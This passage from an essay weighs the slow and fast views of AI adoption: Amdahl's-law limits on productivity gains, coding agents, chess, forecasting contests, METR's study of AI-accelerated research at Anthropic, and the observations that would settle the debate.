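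Programming is unusual in several ways besides the automatic tests that Kahn pointed out. The work consists of text files on a computer, so an agent can have the same access as a person. Programmers already kept every version of their code and reviewed each other's changes before agents existed, so they had a way to catch and undo an agent's mistakes. They rarely need a licence, and they can alter the tools themselves when something annoys them. Programmers skipped much of the last of the four stages because their profession had already done it for other reasons.

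Even so, the gains shrink on the way from a single task to a finished product. The arithmetic, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Here, s is the share of the work that AI helps with and k is how many times faster it makes that share. If writing code takes 40% of a project and AI does it five times as fast, the project goes about 1.5 times as fast. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to find out what customers want, check the result and put it into service.

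A survey by the software company Atlassian suggests that checking AI output has become a burden. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year, even though the tools got much better. Engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. A fall that steep can't come only from extra checking. Some of the 68% may have been guessing in their early enthusiasm, and others may now be measuring the time saved against last year's AI instead of against working without it. Atlassian sells tools for organising this kind of work, so it has an interest in the finding.

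### The case for a much faster change

Critics of the slow view think it describes tools, while the newest systems are closer to workers. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory to benefit from motors, but an employer who hires a remote accountant doesn't rebuild anything, because the new employee reads the files, asks colleagues how things work and adapts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker". He also expected firms to integrate earlier, weaker systems so slowly that many would go almost directly from making little use of AI to having it do whole jobs. If he is right, slow uptake like today's would be expected just before a very sudden change. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar position, in which capable enough systems would solve their own deployment problems.

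This is a serious argument, and the thinking models are a small example of it, since a better product made it unnecessary for people to learn. But a remote accountant has things an agent lacks, such as a professional qualification and legal responsibility for what they sign. Klarna and Ford also found that their AI lacked knowledge their experienced staff had. An agent that can learn on the job would fix that problem, but qualifications and legal responsibility depend on legislators and insurers.

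The other main argument from this side is that AI models improve quickly. An electric motor installed in 1900 did much the same job ten years later, so owners could take their time. AI models improve several times while a hospital negotiates its first contract, so buyers lose more by waiting, and uses appear that nobody planned for. Fast improvement can also delay adoption. Buyers may prefer to wait for the next version, and people who have built a routine around one model lose that routine when the company withdraws the model, as GPT-4o's users did. Fast improvement seems most likely to speed up adoption where it removes work for the user, and least likely to do so where a firm has to recertify each version.

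*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay by a critic who would like Narayanan and Kapoor to be right, argues that AI resembles social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years rather than decades, more than it does electricity or the PC. More fundamentally, it argues that every earlier technology gave people better tools for their own thinking, while AI can do some of the thinking. The essay also objects that an argument from continuity can be used against any prediction of radical change, including a correct one.

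The essay's best historical case is chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and afterwards promoted contests in which a person and a computer played as a team. For years such teams beat the strongest programs, but by about 2013 the human partner added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor think the useful comparison is between people with AI and AI alone, and the essay answers that in chess, people with AI stopped having an advantage.

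The chess example is good evidence against assuming that people will always improve on a machine's work, but it doesn't show how quickly the economy changes. Nobody sues over a chess program's moves, and replacing a player with one requires no reorganisation. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

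Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also published a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025. They disagreed partly about the limits of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what happens is unpredictable for anyone. Alexander saw no reason why evolution should have brought people close to the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human performance depends on training and tools, including AI, rather than biology. Their prediction has narrowly held so far. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), for Metaculus, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

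### AI research inside the laboratories

Alexander thought the main question was whether AI will automate AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A laboratory that uses AI for its own research avoids most of the barriers on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. The company that trains the model also builds the tool, employs the people who use it and decides how they work. It doesn't need to buy the tool or persuade a regulator, and its staff are among the most expert users. *AI 2027* therefore sets the decisive events within one company, before most other firms have changed much.

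The strongest evidence for this view is METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR tentatively credited AI with most of the company's recent acceleration and found no bottleneck that would obviously stop it over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this finding puts progress several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Two weeks later, a second METR analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), supported the same view using public models, but warned that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

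Outsiders can check little of the Anthropic study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be read in several plausible ways. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, a limitation it shares with the evidence on coding and mathematics.

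Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argued in 2025 that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design. Their argument is persuasive for hospitals and courts but less so for a laboratory, where the remaining obstacles are mainly chips, electricity and the time experiments take, and AI can help to use all of these more efficiently. A laboratory could also go twice as fast without changing how quickly an insurer adopts anything, so each side may be right about the setting it has studied most closely.

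### The November 2026 position

Five days after METR's study came out, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and restated the slow view, conceding more about AI's abilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI a transformative technology, but they still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects.

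Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles. Many AI chief executives, and some of their fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously, so they assume that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing professions and rules from change. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

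Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. They agree with sceptics that clinical trials take years, which limits how soon AI could cure most diseases, but they think the next step is to ask how to make testing faster. Suppose a new drug needs two years of discovery and eight years of trials and approval. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, the total would fall from 10 years to 8.2. Cutting trials and approval by a quarter instead would reduce it to 8 years, and doing both would reduce it to 6.2. On this view, regulatory reform of testing could matter as much to patients as a better model.

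In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that the field was nowhere close to AI self-improvement, but they now say they take the possibility seriously and plan regular tests for early warnings. They still dispute the usual evidence, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first test, agents built on leading models wrote AI research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. These agents predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the researchers intend to repeat the test with better models.

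### Observations that would favour each side

If expert reviewers start accepting such papers written without human help, people who expect slow change will lose their main reason for doubting that the speed-up at Anthropic extends to research as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens, and that they would then probably be entirely wrong.

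Narayanan said in 2025 that he would change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents came close to this for programmers in the winter of 2025–26. For other office work, an agent usually still needs someone to connect it to the right records and decide what it may do.

Outside the laboratories, the best evidence for the view that adoption will be fast would be firms in regulated fields, such as accountancy, that gave an agent a whole job, changed almost nothing else and saw their output rise within months. One such firm would be weaker evidence than many, since a company that announces a success may be unusual. The view would also gain support if long-standing users saved steadily more time with each new generation of models.

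The strongest evidence for the slow view would be that the benefits went mainly to firms that had redesigned their work, while firms that used the same models but kept their old processes gained little. Economists could test this by comparing companies that buy the same tools. The slow view would also be more convincing if coding agents kept improving but finished software reached customers no faster. Growth in the number of users would not help settle the question, because both sides expect it.
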